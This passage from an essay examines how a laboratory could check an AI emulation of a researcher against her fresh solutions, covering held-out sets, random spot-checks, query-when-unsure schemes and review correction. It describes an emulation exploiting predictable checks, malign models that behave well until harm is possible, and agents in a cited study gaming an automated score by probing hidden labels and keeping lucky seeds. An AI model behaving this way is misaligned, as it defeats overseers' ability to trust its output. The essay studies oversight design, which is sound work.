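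Ana's emulation would have decades of her writing on the subjects it works on, which is much better material than a questionnaire. But its problems are much harder than survey questions. Until someone tests emulated researchers, a laboratory has no good reason to assume that an emulation matching the original on one kind of problem will match on another, so the laboratory should hold out some of each kind.

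### How a held-out set wears out

Ana took more than a year to produce thirty fresh solutions, so the laboratory will want to reuse them, but each use can make them less useful for later checks.

The most obvious way to use up held-out problems is to train the emulation on Ana's solutions to them. The solutions are recent, show her working on new problems, and are probably the best training material the developers could get. But after training, they are no better as a test than her old papers, so Ana has to solve new problems. Leaks have the same effect by accident, for example when Ana publishes a solution that the next version of the underlying language model is trained on, or mentions one in notes that go into her record.

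Choosing among emulations by their scores also spoils the held-out set, even if no emulation ever sees a solution. Suppose developers build 20 versions of Ana's emulation, each with a true mismatch rate of 30 per cent, and test them all on the same ten problems. Each version has a 3 per cent chance of matching on all ten, and if the versions err independently, there is a 44 per cent chance that at least one does. The developers would then release that version with an upper bound of 26 per cent on its mismatch rate, although the true rate is 30 per cent.

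If the developers choose all 20 versions before the test, they can correct for this by demanding stronger evidence. They would set the threshold at one chance in 400 instead of one in 20, and would need 20 straight matches instead of ten to reach the same bound of 26 per cent. The correction is harder when they adjust the emulation in response to its scores and retest it. Each new version then depends on earlier scores on the held-out problems, and the emulation can gradually come to fit those problems in particular.

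*Generalization in Adaptive Data Analysis and Holdout Reuse* (Dwork et al., 2015) proposes a reusable holdout for this situation. The analyst works freely with the training data but can consult the held-out data only through an algorithm. In one version, the algorithm compares the values of a result on the two sets. If the values roughly agree, it returns the training value, which reveals almost nothing about the held-out data. If they differ, it returns the held-out value with random noise added, and it allows only a limited number of such answers.

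Adding noise to the scores works best with large sets of problems. *The Generic Holdout* (2018) notes that the number of bad hypotheses the method can handle grows only with the square of the set's size. Ana's set has 30 problems, so each one moves the score by more than three percentage points, and noise large enough to hide a single problem would also hide most of the differences the developers care about. They would probably do better to choose among versions with one small batch of problems and test the winner once on another. The testers could also withhold the individual results and tell the developers only whether the emulation passed.

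Even a set that nobody misuses goes out of date, because Ana's views change and her solutions show what she thought when she wrote them. If she later loses faith in a line of research, an emulation that changes with her will start to fail on her old problems, while one that still imitates the earlier Ana will pass. Telling the emulation the date may not solve this. Zhang and Ma tested twins on surveys from different stages of the Covid-19 pandemic, and adding the date and recent events to the prompt barely changed their accuracy.

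Ageing also limits how small the bound can get. The 299 problems in the table would take Ana 11.5 years, and by the end the first of them would test an emulation of who she used to be. If her views on her subject last about two years, she can solve at most 52 problems in that time, and a perfect record gives a bound of 5.6 per cent. If she spends half her time on her own research, she can solve 26, and the bound rises to 11 per cent.

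## Spot-checking an emulation in use

A held-out set tests an emulation before the laboratory relies on it, and starts to go out of date as soon as Ana finishes it. Spot-checking continues for as long as the emulation is in use. From time to time, a colleague draws one of the problems the emulation is working on, and Ana solves it too. Because these problems come from the emulation's real work, they are always current, and the laboratory doesn't have to guess what kinds of problem the emulation will face.

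### Asking at random

The alignment researcher Paul Christiano proposed a version of this when he was a doctoral student. Kumar (2016), in *AI Researcher Paul Christiano*, lists a recommended grant of $50,000 for his project, Counterfactual Human Oversight. Arbital's *Human in counterfactual loop*, a post from Christiano's blog on controlling AI, describes the procedure. Each time a system needs a person's judgement, it tosses a biased coin with a small chance of heads, say 0.001 per cent. On heads, the person receives the context and gives an answer, possibly long after the decision. Either way, the system predicts what the person would answer if the coin came up heads, and acts on that prediction.

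Christiano's examples are systems that trade assets or operate heavy machinery, where a person might spend minutes or hours on a decision that the machine makes in seconds. A person who sees only a few of the decisions can oversee many machines and think longer about each case. The same reasoning applies to Ana's emulation, except that one consultation takes her 80 hours.

The coin flip works only if the system can't predict it. Otherwise the system could learn to imitate the person closely on the cases that will be compared and do something else on the rest. Arbital's *Counterfactual oversight vs. training data*, also by Christiano, places the flip after the system has made its decision. If the system can't predict the flip, there is no noticeable difference between the cases it learns from and the cases it handles alone, so good behaviour on the first carries over to the second. Christiano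 doubts that anyone will need a cryptographic random number generator. A laboratory could still make the checks predictable, for example by never checking a problem while Ana is on holiday. An emulation with access to her calendar could then tell which problems nobody will check.

*Counterfactual Oracles = online supervised learning with random selection of training episodes* (Dai, 2019) emphasises another condition, that the system must not influence the person's answer. For a single problem, Ana can meet this condition by not looking at the emulation's answer. It becomes harder to meet after a year of use, when the laboratory has funded projects that the emulation recommended and the results have shaped Ana's opinions. She and the emulation may then agree on a new problem because the emulation's earlier answers changed her mind.

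Christiano gives two reasons for keeping the chance of a consultation above zero. First, a person who steps in once a century may forget what the job is. He considers this a weak requirement, since one person could watch over thousands of machines and review a few decisions a day or a month. Second, the system needs examples of the person's judgement. A capable system needs few, because it can use other evidence. For example, somebody who hears "Please be careful with those boxes" can predict that the speaker will object to a plan that involves dropping them. A weak system may have to consult the person regularly.

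The first reason is stronger for research than for supervision, because forgetting how to solve problems would be a bigger loss for Ana than forgetting how to review them. The second reason seems to conflict with testing, because a solution used to train the emulation can no longer test it. Spot-checks avoid this conflict if the judge compares the two answers before the developers train the emulation on Ana's, since the next check will use a new problem. But each round of training changes the emulation, so a long run of matches will include some by earlier versions.

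### How long drift goes unnoticed

Spot-checks also detect drift, which is a third reason to keep the chance above zero. Suppose that after some change, a share *f* of the emulation's answers no longer match Ana's, and that a colleague draws each problem for a spot-check with probability *p*. Each problem then has probability *pf* of revealing a mismatch, so Ana catches the first one after 1/(*pf*) problems on average. By then, she has produced an average of 1/*f* fresh solutions, and the emulation has given an average of 1/*p* mismatched answers, including the one she catches.

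| Spot-check rate *p* | Share of bad answers *f* | Problems until the first caught mismatch | Fresh solutions | Bad answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 10% | 200 | 10 | 20 |
| 1% | 10% | 1,000 | 10 | 100 |
| 0.001% | 10% | 1,000,000 | 10 | 100,000 |
| 5% | 2% | 1,000 | 50 | 20 |
| 1% | 2% | 5,000 | 50 | 100 |

The number of fresh solutions Ana needs to catch drift depends only on how bad the drift is. If one answer in ten is bad, she needs ten solutions, or 20 weeks of work, at any spot-check rate. The number of bad answers that get through before then depends only on the rate. Lowering it from 5 to 1 per cent lets through five times as many and doesn't reduce the work of catching the drift. It does save time while nothing is wrong, cutting her checking from four hours to 48 minutes for each problem the emulation answers. The best rate therefore depends on how much of the speedup the laboratory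 is willing to give up.

Christiano offered the table's reckless-looking 0.001 per cent as an example for systems that make huge numbers of small decisions. A laboratory that asks its emulation which projects to fund makes far fewer decisions, and each matters more.

These are averages, and the waiting time varies a lot. At *p* = 5% and *f* = 10%, Ana catches the drift within 139 problems half of the time. One time in twenty, she still hasn't caught it after about 600 problems, by which point the emulation has given about 60 bad answers and she has solved about 30 problems without finding a mismatch. The calculation is the same as for 30 held-out problems.

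After one mismatch, the laboratory still doesn't know which other answers are bad or when the drift began. Nine matches before the mismatch don't show that the earlier answers are good, because an emulation with a 10 per cent mismatch rate would match nine times in a row 39 per cent of the time. At that rate, if the drift began 200 problems ago, about 19 of the 190 answers Ana has not checked are bad. She can solve all 190 problems herself, which would take more than seven years, or the laboratory can throw those answers away.

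The formula also treats every mismatch as a sign of drift, but Ana wouldn't always match herself. If a faithful emulation fails to match her on 5 per cent of problems for this reason alone, she will find a mismatch once every 20 fresh solutions on average. The laboratory could respond to each mismatch by running the sequential test from the previous section on problems drawn at random from the emulation's recent work. At a true mismatch rate of 5 per cent, that test takes 14 more fresh solutions on average, so 14 of every 34 problems she solves would go to investigating false alarms. If the true rate jumps to 30 per cent, the first mismatch comes after three or four fresh solutions and the test takes about ten more, so Ana needs about 26 weeks to confirm the change.

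Christiano points out that similar systems can share training data, which lowers the cost of each. Identical copies can also share spot-checks, but copies that drift separately make detection harder. If ten copies have developed separately and only one has drifted, giving bad answers a tenth of the time, then only 1 per cent of all answers are bad. Ana would need to produce 100 fresh solutions on average to find one bad answer, which is almost four years of work.

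### Asking when unsure

In a random spot-check programme, Ana spends most of her time on problems the emulation has answered well. Her time would be better spent if the emulation consulted her mainly on problems it was likely to get wrong. *Fully General Online Imitation Learning* (Cohen, Hutter and Nanda, 2022) describes a system that does this and proves that it asks for help less and less often.

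The system starts with a large set of models of the person. Each model gives the probability of every action the person might take in any situation. Each also has a weight, the system's current probability that the model is the true one. Whenever the person acts, models that gave the action a high probability gain weight and the others lose it. At each step the system ranks the models by weight and keeps those that are still plausible, meaning that a model's weight is at least a fraction *α* of the combined weight of that model and all the models ranked above it.

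For each possible action, the system takes the lowest probability that any of the remaining models gives. It acts with those probabilities. If the models disagree, the lowest values add up to less than one, and the system asks the person with the probability that is left over:

*θ* = 1 − Σ (lowest probability of each action among the plausible models)

Suppose an emulation of Ana has to choose between two projects, and two models of her are still plausible. One gives her an 80 per cent chance of choosing the first project, and the other gives her 50 per cent. The emulation picks each project with the lower of the two probabilities the models give it, which is 50 per cent for the first and 20 per cent for the second. In the remaining 30 per cent of cases, it asks Ana. If both models gave 80 per cent, it would never ask, even though Ana's choice would still be uncertain. The emulation therefore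 asks because of uncertainty about which model of Ana is right, not because Ana's choices vary from day to day.

The theorem on asking, which Cohen and colleagues call Limited Querying, bounds the sum of the cubed asking probabilities over all steps *t*:

E[Σ *θ*(*t*)³] ≤ |*A*| · *α*^(−3) · (24/*w* + 12)

Here E is the average over everything that might happen, |*A*| is the number of possible actions, and *w* is the true model's starting weight. Since the sum is finite, the asking probability must shrink towards zero, although the system may never stop asking. For example, if the probability fell as one over the square root of the number of steps, the sum of its cubes would be finite, but the person would still get about 200 questions in the first 10,000 steps and 2,000 in the first million.

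A small *α* makes the system consider more models, and the chance that it ever drops the true one is at most *α*/*w*. Cohen and colleagues recommend setting *α* a few orders of magnitude below *w*. But a small *α* also raises the bound on how much the system asks, and at the recommended setting that bound grows with the fourth power of 1/*w*. They call this dependence a weakness of their approach and don't know whether it can be improved.

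They illustrate the method with a travel agency employee who chooses restaurants for three fussy clients. For each request she decides on four features, such as whether the restaurant should have a Michelin star. Each client wants each feature one third of the time, two thirds of the time or always, which gives 3¹², or about half a million, possible models of the employee. A client quits once the recommendations no longer look like hers. In 20 runs of 32,768 steps, the imitator asked her 487 times on average, and no client quit.

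Five in eight steps contain no request, and on those every model predicts that the employee does nothing. The 487 questions therefore came from only about 12,300 requests, so Ana still handled 4 per cent of them. The imitator had to learn only twelve numbers, each with three possible values. At 80 hours a question, answering all 487 would take Ana almost 19 years of full-time work.

The theorem doesn't explain why the imitator did as well as it did. If all the models start with equal weight, the bound on the sum of the cubed probabilities of asking is about 2 × 10⁵⁰, but over 32,768 steps that sum can't exceed 32,768 anyway. The theorem guarantees that the probability of asking eventually falls toward zero, but it gives no useful estimate of how many hours Ana would need.

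The proof also assumes that one of the models matches the person exactly. Cohen and colleagues call this a main weakness, because a computational model of a person will always differ somewhat from the person. People who fine-tune a language model on Ana's papers don't have a list of models of her. They could build several emulations from different starting points and ask Ana when these disagree. Cohen and colleagues describe an earlier experiment in which researchers found an imitator more robust when it consulted the person whenever a group of imitators disagreed, but their own theorem doesn't cover that method.

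### How many questions the theory requires

michaelcohen (2021), in *Formal Solution to the Inner Alignment Problem*, presented an early version of the result to other alignment researchers, and Christiano replied with a hard case. There are *N* models of a person, only one of them right, and *N* decisions that could end in catastrophe. On one of these decisions, which nobody can identify in advance, all the wrong models recommend the same catastrophic action. On each of the others, a single wrong model objects to the right action and the rest support it.

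In each of these decisions, one model disagrees with all the others. The lone model is right only once, and nobody can tell when, so the system has to ask about all *N* decisions. If the models all start with equal weight *w*, that takes 1/*w* questions, whereas in many learning problems the number grows only with the logarithm of 1/*w*. For a model as complex as a person, *w* could be astronomically small.

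Cohen agreed and added that his proven bound was even worse, but he considered the case unrealistic. He expected that in practice at least half of the wrong models with more weight than the true one would fail to predict what the person did next, so each observation would eliminate a large share of them. Christiano answered that the theorem helps less if the method mostly relies on this, and that somebody would have to prove that part too.

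In the comments on *Formal Solution to the Inner Alignment Problem*, the alignment theorist Vanessa Kosoy sketched a way for the system to ask the person fewer questions. She assumes that there are only two possible actions and that the person always acts the same way in the same situation. She also assumes that the true model has a starting weight of at least *δ*, and that all the malign models, which predict the person well until a wrong answer would do harm, have a combined starting weight of at most *ε*. For each action, the system adds up the starting weights of the models that predict it and that the person has not yet contradicted. If one action's total leads by more than *ε*, or no remaining model predicts the other action, the system takes the leading action, and otherwise it asks the person.

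While the total weight of the remaining models is much more than *ε*, the system asks only when they are split almost evenly. Each answer then removes about half of the weight, so this stage takes about log(1/*ε*) questions. After that, each answer removes at least one model, and since each model has a weight of at least *δ*, this stage takes at most about *ε*/*δ* questions. The total is of the order log(1/*ε*) + *ε*/*δ*. If *ε* is one in a thousand and *δ* is one in ten thousand, that is roughly 20 questions, whereas Christiano's hard case would require 10,000.

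Christiano conceded that this settles the number of questions for people who behave deterministically. For people whose answers vary, he expected it to take on the order of *ε*²/*δ*² questions, or about 100 in the same example. But he also gave a significant probability to *ε*/*δ* being 2¹⁰⁰ (about 10³⁰) or more. Kosoy first argued that the ratio should not normally be large, but later withdrew the argument and proposed another way of setting the starting weights, which Christiano found hard to trust.

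Ana's answers vary, so the part Christiano conceded doesn't cover her. A laboratory may also not care whether a model is malign, since an ordinary mistake can have the same effect. If many models fit everything Ana has written but predict different next steps, only she can settle which is right. The number of questions to ask her depends on how many of these models remain, and nobody has counted them for a real person.

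### What each method misses

An emulation that consults the original only when its models disagree will miss errors that all the models share. Suppose Ana lost faith in a line of research last month and hasn't written about it yet. Every model that the developers built from her record predicts that she will support it, so the emulation doesn't consult her. The theory allows for people who change, because its models can depend on the whole history, but this helps only if one of them includes the change Ana made. A random spot-check doesn't depend on the models, so the colleague will check each of these mistakes with the same probability *p* as any other answer.

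Asking Ana when the emulation is unsure works better than spot-checking on problems that look new. If the emulation has to review a type of proof that she has never written about, its models will probably disagree, and it can ask her before anyone acts on an answer. If only 5 per cent of reviews were spot-checked, the first such review would probably go out unchecked.

But research keeps producing unfamiliar cases. The travel agency had the same three clients throughout, so the imitator could learn their tastes once. If one in ten of the laboratory's problems is new enough to make the models disagree, Ana has to solve that tenth, and the share may not fall as the research moves on. Christiano describes a similar difficulty in Arbital's *Synthesizing training data*. He considered a detector that stops the system when a case clearly differs from all the training cases, but observed that it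 might stop too often. For example, it would reject anything that showed today's date.

The laboratory can use both methods together. If one problem in ten is unfamiliar and the laboratory spot-checks 5 per cent of the rest, Ana would solve 14 or 15 problems out of every hundred. The laboratory should use only the random draws to estimate the mismatch rate on the problems that the emulation answers alone. The problems it asks about are among the hardest, so including them would make the estimate too high.

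Asking when unsure also interrupts Ana at unpredictable times, and after each interruption she needs hours to get back into her own project. One earlier experiment that Cohen and colleagues describe addresses this by letting the imitator keep asking for a while once it has started. The person answers more questions in total but is interrupted less often.

### What happens while the original is solving

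A spot-check gives no result until Ana has finished solving the problem, and the emulation keeps working in the meantime. If the problem takes her two weeks, one copy running at 100 times human speed does 200 weeks of work, or almost four years, and answers about 100 problems. If a tenth of the answers are bad, one copy gives ten more bad answers during the check, and a thousand copies give 10,000.

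Ana can therefore sustain a spot-check rate of at most 1 per cent. The table shows that 100 bad answers go out at that rate before she catches the first. If the laboratory drew 5 per cent for checking anyway, she would have a backlog of 104 problems after a year, which would take her another four years to clear, and each comparison would test an older version of the emulation.

The laboratory could stop the emulation after every 100 problems and wait for Ana to solve the one a colleague drew. This would halve the emulation's output, because it would work for two weeks and then wait for two. The check would also achieve little, because if a tenth of the answers were bad, it would find a bad one only one time in ten.

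The emulation's lead also makes each fresh solution take longer. After four years of emulated research, a new problem may depend on dozens of results that the emulation produced and Ana has never seen. To start with the same information, she would have to read them first, which could take weeks. Reading them would also expose her to the emulation's way of thinking, making her solution less independent.

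When the emulation is unsure, it asks Ana and waits for her answer before it acts, so the delay lets through no bad answers on those problems, but it does stop the work. Christiano raised the possibility that many systems might stop at the same time. A surprising new result could make a thousand copies of Ana's emulation unsure at once, and if each had a different question for her, answering them all would take 38 years.

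Delay also affects training. Dai expects a continually learning system to adjust eventually to any change in its circumstances, but warns that it might perform very badly until it does. If the emulation learns about a change only from Ana's fresh solutions, it adjusts no faster than she can solve problems, while its mistakes accumulate a hundred times as fast as hers would.

Christiano notes in *Synthesizing training data* that a system needs frequent oversight to respond quickly to changes. To prepare for these, he suggests having a second system invent cases like those that will come up later, so that the person can judge them in advance. A third system would try to tell the invented cases from real ones, pushing the second to make them realistic. He says the scheme isn't very good, and that one version of it is "completely outlandish given existing learning techniques". For Ana's emulation,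 the second system would have to come up with the problems that next month's research will raise, and that is a good part of doing the research.

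## Ways to use less of the original's time

Held-out problems and spot-checks both require complete fresh solutions from Ana, and a two-week problem takes her about 80 hours. A laboratory can sometimes use less of her time by checking the answers without her, comparing the emulation with work she is doing anyway, asking her for only part of a solution, or using a few fresh solutions to correct many quick reviews.

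### Checking the answer without the original

The kind of research determines whether a laboratory can check an answer without Ana, by an experiment, a benchmark or a proof checker. In *Can we safely automate alignment research?*, Joe Carlsmith sorts research by how people evaluate it. In "number go up" research, they check whether a metric improved, such as a language model's error in predicting text. In normal science, which for him includes biology, physics and mathematics, they also have to judge whether an experiment was informative and what its result means, but new data or a proof can correct them. In conceptual research they have no such data or proofs, so they can only think and argue about a claim. His main examples of conceptual research are philosophy, futurism and some political debates.

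Carlsmith classifies research as conceptual based on how it can be checked, whatever kind of thinking went into it. Relativity was a huge conceptual breakthrough, but it counts as normal science because experiments and mathematics could test it. So does much alignment research, such as the experimental finding that language models fine-tuned on insecure code become misaligned in other ways. Work on threat models, overall strategy and safety cases (arguments that a system is safe enough to use) is mostly conceptual.

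In *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher* (2026), Wen, Qiu and colleagues had AI agents look for ways to train a strong language model using only labels from a weaker one, a stand-in for people supervising systems smarter than themselves. The agents tried to raise a score on which 0 meant the strong model did no better than its weak teacher and 1 meant it did as well as if trained on correct labels. Two of the researchers spent seven days tuning four published methods and reached 0.23. Nine copies of Claude Opus 4.6, working in parallel for five days, reached 0.97 at a cost of about $18,000.

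The test scored every submission automatically, so no expert had to solve the problem again for each new idea. Experts instead spent their time trying to build a test the agents couldn't cheat on, and only partly succeeded. Some agents worked out the hidden labels by submitting both possible answers to a question and seeing which raised the score. Others trained with many random seeds and kept the luckiest run. The researchers had not predicted any of these tricks. The best method also worked on new mathematics and coding data, but another strong one failed on code, and a third brought no clear gain on one of Anthropic's production models. Wen and colleagues therefore recommend testing ideas on entirely new datasets.

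Building such a test takes an expert the same amount of time however many answers it scores. If Ana spends 80 hours on a test that scores a thousand answers, she spends less than five minutes per answer. She may also need time to understand the winning ideas, though Wen and colleagues report that this took them far less time than proposing the ideas would have.

But a test that can score Ana's emulation can also score any other AI system. The nine agents did well without imitating anyone, so a laboratory with a good test has little reason to emulate a particular person. Laboratories have the most reason to emulate someone in conceptual work, such as choosing between two three-year projects, where no such test exists.

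Some conceptual answers contain claims that a colleague can check. If the emulation recommends a project because some training method halves a model's rate of deception, the colleague can rerun the experiment behind that claim. The rerun can show that the premise is false, but not that the emulation left out the consideration that would have decided the matter for Ana.

Carlsmith hopes that AI systems will soon do a great deal of empirical research on how models behave in areas where nobody can judge their output. One case he mentions is a system trained on so much work by one top researcher, whom he calls Bob, that people would trust it to act like Bob even where they can't evaluate its output. He considers it a very open question whether this would work, but one that researchers could study by experiment. Such an experiment would need Bob's own answers to new problems, so it would take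 up his time too.

### Using work the original is doing anyway

Ana already produces fresh solutions when she works on her own problems. When she starts one, a colleague can write the question down and give it to the emulation along with the papers and data she has. The colleague keeps both answers sealed until Ana and the emulation have finished. Ana has to solve the problem anyway, so the comparison takes only the time she spends helping to write down the question and explaining her answer to the judge. If that comes to four hours, it is a twentieth of the time she would need for a separate fresh solution.

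The laboratory doesn't have to run the emulation while Ana is working. It can store a dated copy of the system and its record, then give that copy the question once she has finished. The copy must not have access to anything published after she began, which in practice means giving it a stored set of papers instead of the live web.

Mathematicians have used sealed answers to test AI systems. In *First Proof*, Abouzaid, Blumberg and colleagues (2026) published ten questions that had come up in their own research. They kept the answers encrypted for a week while anyone could try the questions. They didn't grade that round, but *First Proof Second Batch* (2026) describes a formal, graded benchmark that the project built from what it learned from the first round.

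Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, came closer to the comparison that Ana's laboratory needs. They used two papers that had been submitted to NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference, but were not yet public. The question in one was whether a language model's personality breaks down into traits that developers can control by changing the model's internal weights. The task in the other was to build an alarm that goes off when a model that makes predictions from tables of data has become unreliable on new data. The team gave each problem to an agent running Claude Opus 4.8, with six days, $3,000 of model use and graphics processors for experiments. The original authors then reviewed the resulting papers as they would any conference submission.

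The authors rejected both papers, scoring them 2 and 1 out of 6. The agents had done all the engineering, including hundreds of experiments, but had tested their ideas on small or artificial datasets and presented the failures as findings. In the alarm project, the agent tried several signals from inside the model without success and concluded that no such signal could work. Viet Nguyen, who reviewed the paper, agreed from experience that the signals the agent tried don't work but called the general conclusion a "huge leap". A repeat of the alarm project with GPT-5.6 Sol failed in much the same ways.

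These agents' failure is not evidence about emulated researchers, because the agents had none of the authors' private material and were not told to work as the authors would. The reviewers also judged whether the work was good enough to publish, not whether they might have produced it themselves. The design would still save time in checking emulated researchers, because the authors had already spent months on their questions and did not have to solve anything twice. It did use some of their time, and Kirgis and colleagues say they could study only two papers partly because such reviews take experts days.

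This kind of test is less reliable if the AI has already seen the findings or hints of them. The agents in the study had full access to the web, which was safe because nobody had published the findings. An emulation of Ana is more likely to have seen hints, because its developers build it from her notes, drafts and messages, which probably include her early thoughts on the current problem. The laboratory has to stop adding to this record before she first takes up the question. Even then some hints will remain, because most of her projects grow out of earlier ones.

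The question can also reveal what a researcher learned during the project. The study's authors wrote their questions without pointing to promising approaches, but only after months of work. In the question on personality traits, they asked for changes to the model's weights and described the main alternative as flawed. In the one on the alarm, they listed special features of the models and added that a detector that ignored these features would leave signal unused. A researcher starting from nothing might have needed weeks to reach either point. Ana should therefore write her question before she begins the work, even if it later proves to be a poor one.

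A harder problem with using Ana's own work is that she chooses it. She picks problems that she finds interesting and thinks she can solve, and the emulation gets the rest, so testing the emulation on her problems probably makes it look too good. Once the laboratory trusts the emulation, Ana may instead keep the hardest problems because the emulation can't do them, and the test then probably makes it look too bad. Collecting more of the same problems doesn't correct either bias.

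The laboratory can save Ana's time by pooling its problems and drawing her share at random. Suppose it has 100 problems and Ana has 1,000 research hours a year, enough for 12 of them. A colleague draws 12 for her, and the emulation answers all 100 without seeing her solutions. Her 12 answers are useful work and also a random sample of the pool. If the emulation matches all 12, the upper bound on its mismatch rate is 22 per cent, and the comparisons have taken 48 hours of her year instead of 960.

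This works only if Ana accepts whichever problems are drawn. She can't choose her own, and the laboratory can't assign her to the ones where she is most needed. If she can refuse some, the sample is no longer random, as METR found with its programmers.

### Asking for part of a solution

For a two-week problem, Ana could write only the plan, which might take two hours, or do only the first day's work. She could also predict how an experiment will turn out, which takes minutes.

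The saving is smaller than it looks, because the ten hours of overhead in the earlier example stay the same. A two-hour plan then takes 12 hours in total and a day's work takes 18, both still far less than 80 hours.

Whether the shorter test is worthwhile depends on *v*, the share of the emulation's mismatches that are visible after the first day. A complete comparison takes 80 hours and reveals every mismatch that occurs in it, while a one-day comparison takes 18 hours and reveals only the share *v*. The one-day version therefore finds more mismatches per hour if *v* is greater than 18/80, or 22.5 per cent. But it can't find mismatches that appear only after the first day, however many times Ana repeats it.

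The study by Kirgis and colleagues suggests that *v* may be small. Both reviewing authors noted that the agents' first hypotheses resembled their own early approaches, and were impressed by the agents' reading of the literature. The agents would have done well if the reviewers had compared only the plans, but they went wrong afterwards. The agent on the personality question had planned at least 36 hours of exploration with three methods, but settled on one after five hours. The agent on the alarm question considered six approaches, gave up all of them within 14 hours and never returned to exploring, although it had more than 100 hours left. Two projects by agents that weren't emulating anyone can't establish a general rule, but the pattern is plausible because a plan draws on what people have already written, while a researcher's reaction to a disappointing result depends more on personal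 judgement.

A better partial test would therefore look at decisions in the middle of a project. A colleague could show Ana the emulation's log up to the point where an experiment has just failed and ask her what she would do next. If reading the log takes two hours and deciding takes one, she could make 26 decisions in the time one full solution takes. The colleague should draw the points at random from a list of every point where the emulation changed course or chose not to, because the failures in the study were partly failures to change course.

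The rate at which an emulation's decisions match Ana's doesn't directly give the rate at which its solutions match hers. If a project involves ten decisions and the emulation has an independent 95 per cent chance of agreeing with Ana on each, it follows her path to the end in only about 60 per cent of projects. But two researchers can reach the same conclusion by different routes, so some of the other 40 per cent may still match. Working out how the two rates are related requires some complete solutions to compare. Ana would also have to judge some situations that the emulation reached but she never would have.

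Predictions take the least of the original's time. Before an experiment runs, Ana and the emulation each write down what they expect, and the comparison takes her a few minutes. Its value depends on how much her prediction differs from what others would say. Before the agents in the study began, 12 collaborators estimated the chance that an agent's paper would earn at least a weak acceptance from the original authors. Two put it at 10 per cent or less, five at 20 to 30 per cent, four at 40 to 60 per cent and one at 95 per cent. If an emulation of the most optimistic collaborator had also given 95 per cent, that would have shown that it had picked up something individual. If an emulation of one of the five had given 25 per cent, it would have matched the other four just as well as its original. Agreement on predictions may also be weak evidence of agreement on what to do, since the digital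 twins in the survey studies matched people's stated views better than their choices.

Ana could instead solve short problems from start to finish. Carlsmith describes a similar approach for AI systems in general, in which developers train a system on problems of one difficulty, test it on somewhat harder ones, and treat the result as evidence about problems too hard to check. The laboratory could compare Ana and her emulation on one-day problems and then on three-day ones. If the match rate is lower on the three-day problems, that is a strong reason to distrust the emulation on two-week problems. A steady match rate would be weaker evidence in the emulation's favor, because a long project involves decisions about when to give up and start again that rarely arise in a day.

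### Correcting quick reviews with a few fresh solutions

In a review, someone reads the emulation's answer and estimates how well it would match Ana's, without solving the problem first. Suppose Ana does this herself in two hours and gives each answer a score from 0 to 100. Her scores may be too high on average, because she can read a fluent argument and come to believe she would have thought of it. In that case, more reviews would make the laboratory's estimate more precise without correcting the bias.

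A few fresh solutions can measure how far off the reviews are. Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues (2023), in *Prediction-Powered Inference*, developed a general method for combining many cheap predictions with a small number of trustworthy measurements. Let *f* be the review score of an answer and *Y* the score that the judge gives it after comparing it with a fresh solution. Ana reviews *N* answers, and for another *n* the laboratory obtains both scores. The estimate of the emulation's average true score is

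estimate = (1/*N*) Σ *f* − (1/*n*) Σ (*f* − *Y*)

with the first sum over the *N* answers and the second over the *n*. If 120 reviews average 90, and on ten other answers the reviews average 92 while the full comparisons average 84, the reviews are eight points too generous and the estimate is 82.

The uncertainty of this estimate, expressed as a variance, is

*s_f*²/*N* + *s_r*²/*n*

where *s_f* is the spread (standard deviation) of the review scores and *s_r* is the spread of their errors, *f* − *Y*. The size of the average error doesn't appear. A reviewer who is always exactly eight points too generous has an error spread of zero, and one fresh solution would be enough to correct every review. What costs Ana time is a reviewer who is three points too generous on one answer and 20 on the next.

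Now let a review cost *c_f* hours and a fresh solution *c_Y* hours. One more hour of reviewing buys 1/*c_f* reviews and lowers the variance by about *s_f*²/(*N*² *c_f*). One more hour on fresh solutions lowers it by about *s_r*²/(*n*² *c_Y*). If one of these is larger, the laboratory should move hours towards it, so at the best split they are equal. Setting them equal and solving gives

*n*/*N* = (*s_r*/*s_f*) × √(*c_f*/*c_Y*)

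If a review takes two hours, a fresh solution takes 80, and the errors vary half as much as the scores, the ratio is 0.5 × √(2/80), or 0.079. Ana should therefore produce about one fresh solution for every 13 reviews. Because of the square root, the best mix changes slowly as these times change. If reviews took half an hour, a quarter as long, she would still need one fresh solution for every 25 reviews.

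The table gives the hours Ana needs to match the precision of 30 fresh solutions, which would take her 2,400 hours without reviews. It assumes that review scores and full scores have the same spread, that the errors vary half as much, and that she also reviews the answers to the problems she solves.

| Ana's time per review | Fresh solutions | Further reviews | Ana's total time |
|---|---|---|---|
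| None (somebody else reviews) | 8 | 480 | 640 hours |
| 2 hours | 10 | 120 | 1,060 hours |
| 8 hours | 12 | 80 | 1,696 hours |
| 16 hours | 14 | 65 | 2,384 hours |

The method saves more than half of her time if each review takes two hours, but almost none if each takes 16. The reviewers in the study by Kirgis and colleagues needed days for each paper, so the method could save her no time on long research problems.

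The assumption about errors is also demanding. If the two scores have the same spread, errors half as large mean a correlation of about 0.88 between review and full comparison. Few reviewers are likely to be that good. Kirgis and colleagues recall that when two NeurIPS committees judged the same papers, the committees disagreed on about a quarter of the accept-or-reject decisions. At a correlation of 0.5, the errors vary as much as the scores themselves, and the basic method does worse than fresh solutions alone. *PPI++* (2023) fixes this by giving the predictions a weight, set from the data, that shrinks when the predictions are poor. The weighted version would save Ana about a tenth of her time with two-hour reviews and a correlation of 0.5.

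If Ana does the reviewing, she has to review the emulation's answer and solve the same problem for each of the *n* answers with both scores. If she reviews first, her solution is no longer fresh. If she solves first, she reviews with her own answer in mind and will be more accurate than on the other answers, so the correction comes out too small. The simplest fix is to have somebody else review everything, which also saves Ana the reviewing time. A colleague who knows her work could do it, though probably less accurately. The experts on Dennett picked out his answers only about half the time.

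An AI model could review for even less, but the laboratory would have to find out whether it can tell good answers from bad. In the study by Kirgis and colleagues, AI reviewers raised many of the same objections as the original authors, and the agents' own reviewer never accepted a draft. But both papers were bad, so the team couldn't say whether that reviewer recognised poor work or simply rejected everything. One outside tool recommended accepting early drafts. To calibrate an AI reviewer for Ana's emulation, the laboratory needs fresh solutions to some problems the emulation handled well and some it handled badly.

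Both sets of answers must be random draws from the emulation's work. The 2023 method assumes in its basic form that the checked and unchecked cases come from the same population. Suppose half of the problems are short and half are long, and the reviewer scores answers to the short ones four points too high and answers to the long ones 20 points too high. The right correction is 12 points. If Ana solves only short problems because they fit her schedule, the laboratory subtracts four points, and the estimate stays eight points too high however many she solves. The estimate is also biased if the reviewer reads only the answers that look important, because the average then describes only those answers. A colleague should draw Ana's problems only after the reviews are in, or the reviewer may take extra care with the answers to them.

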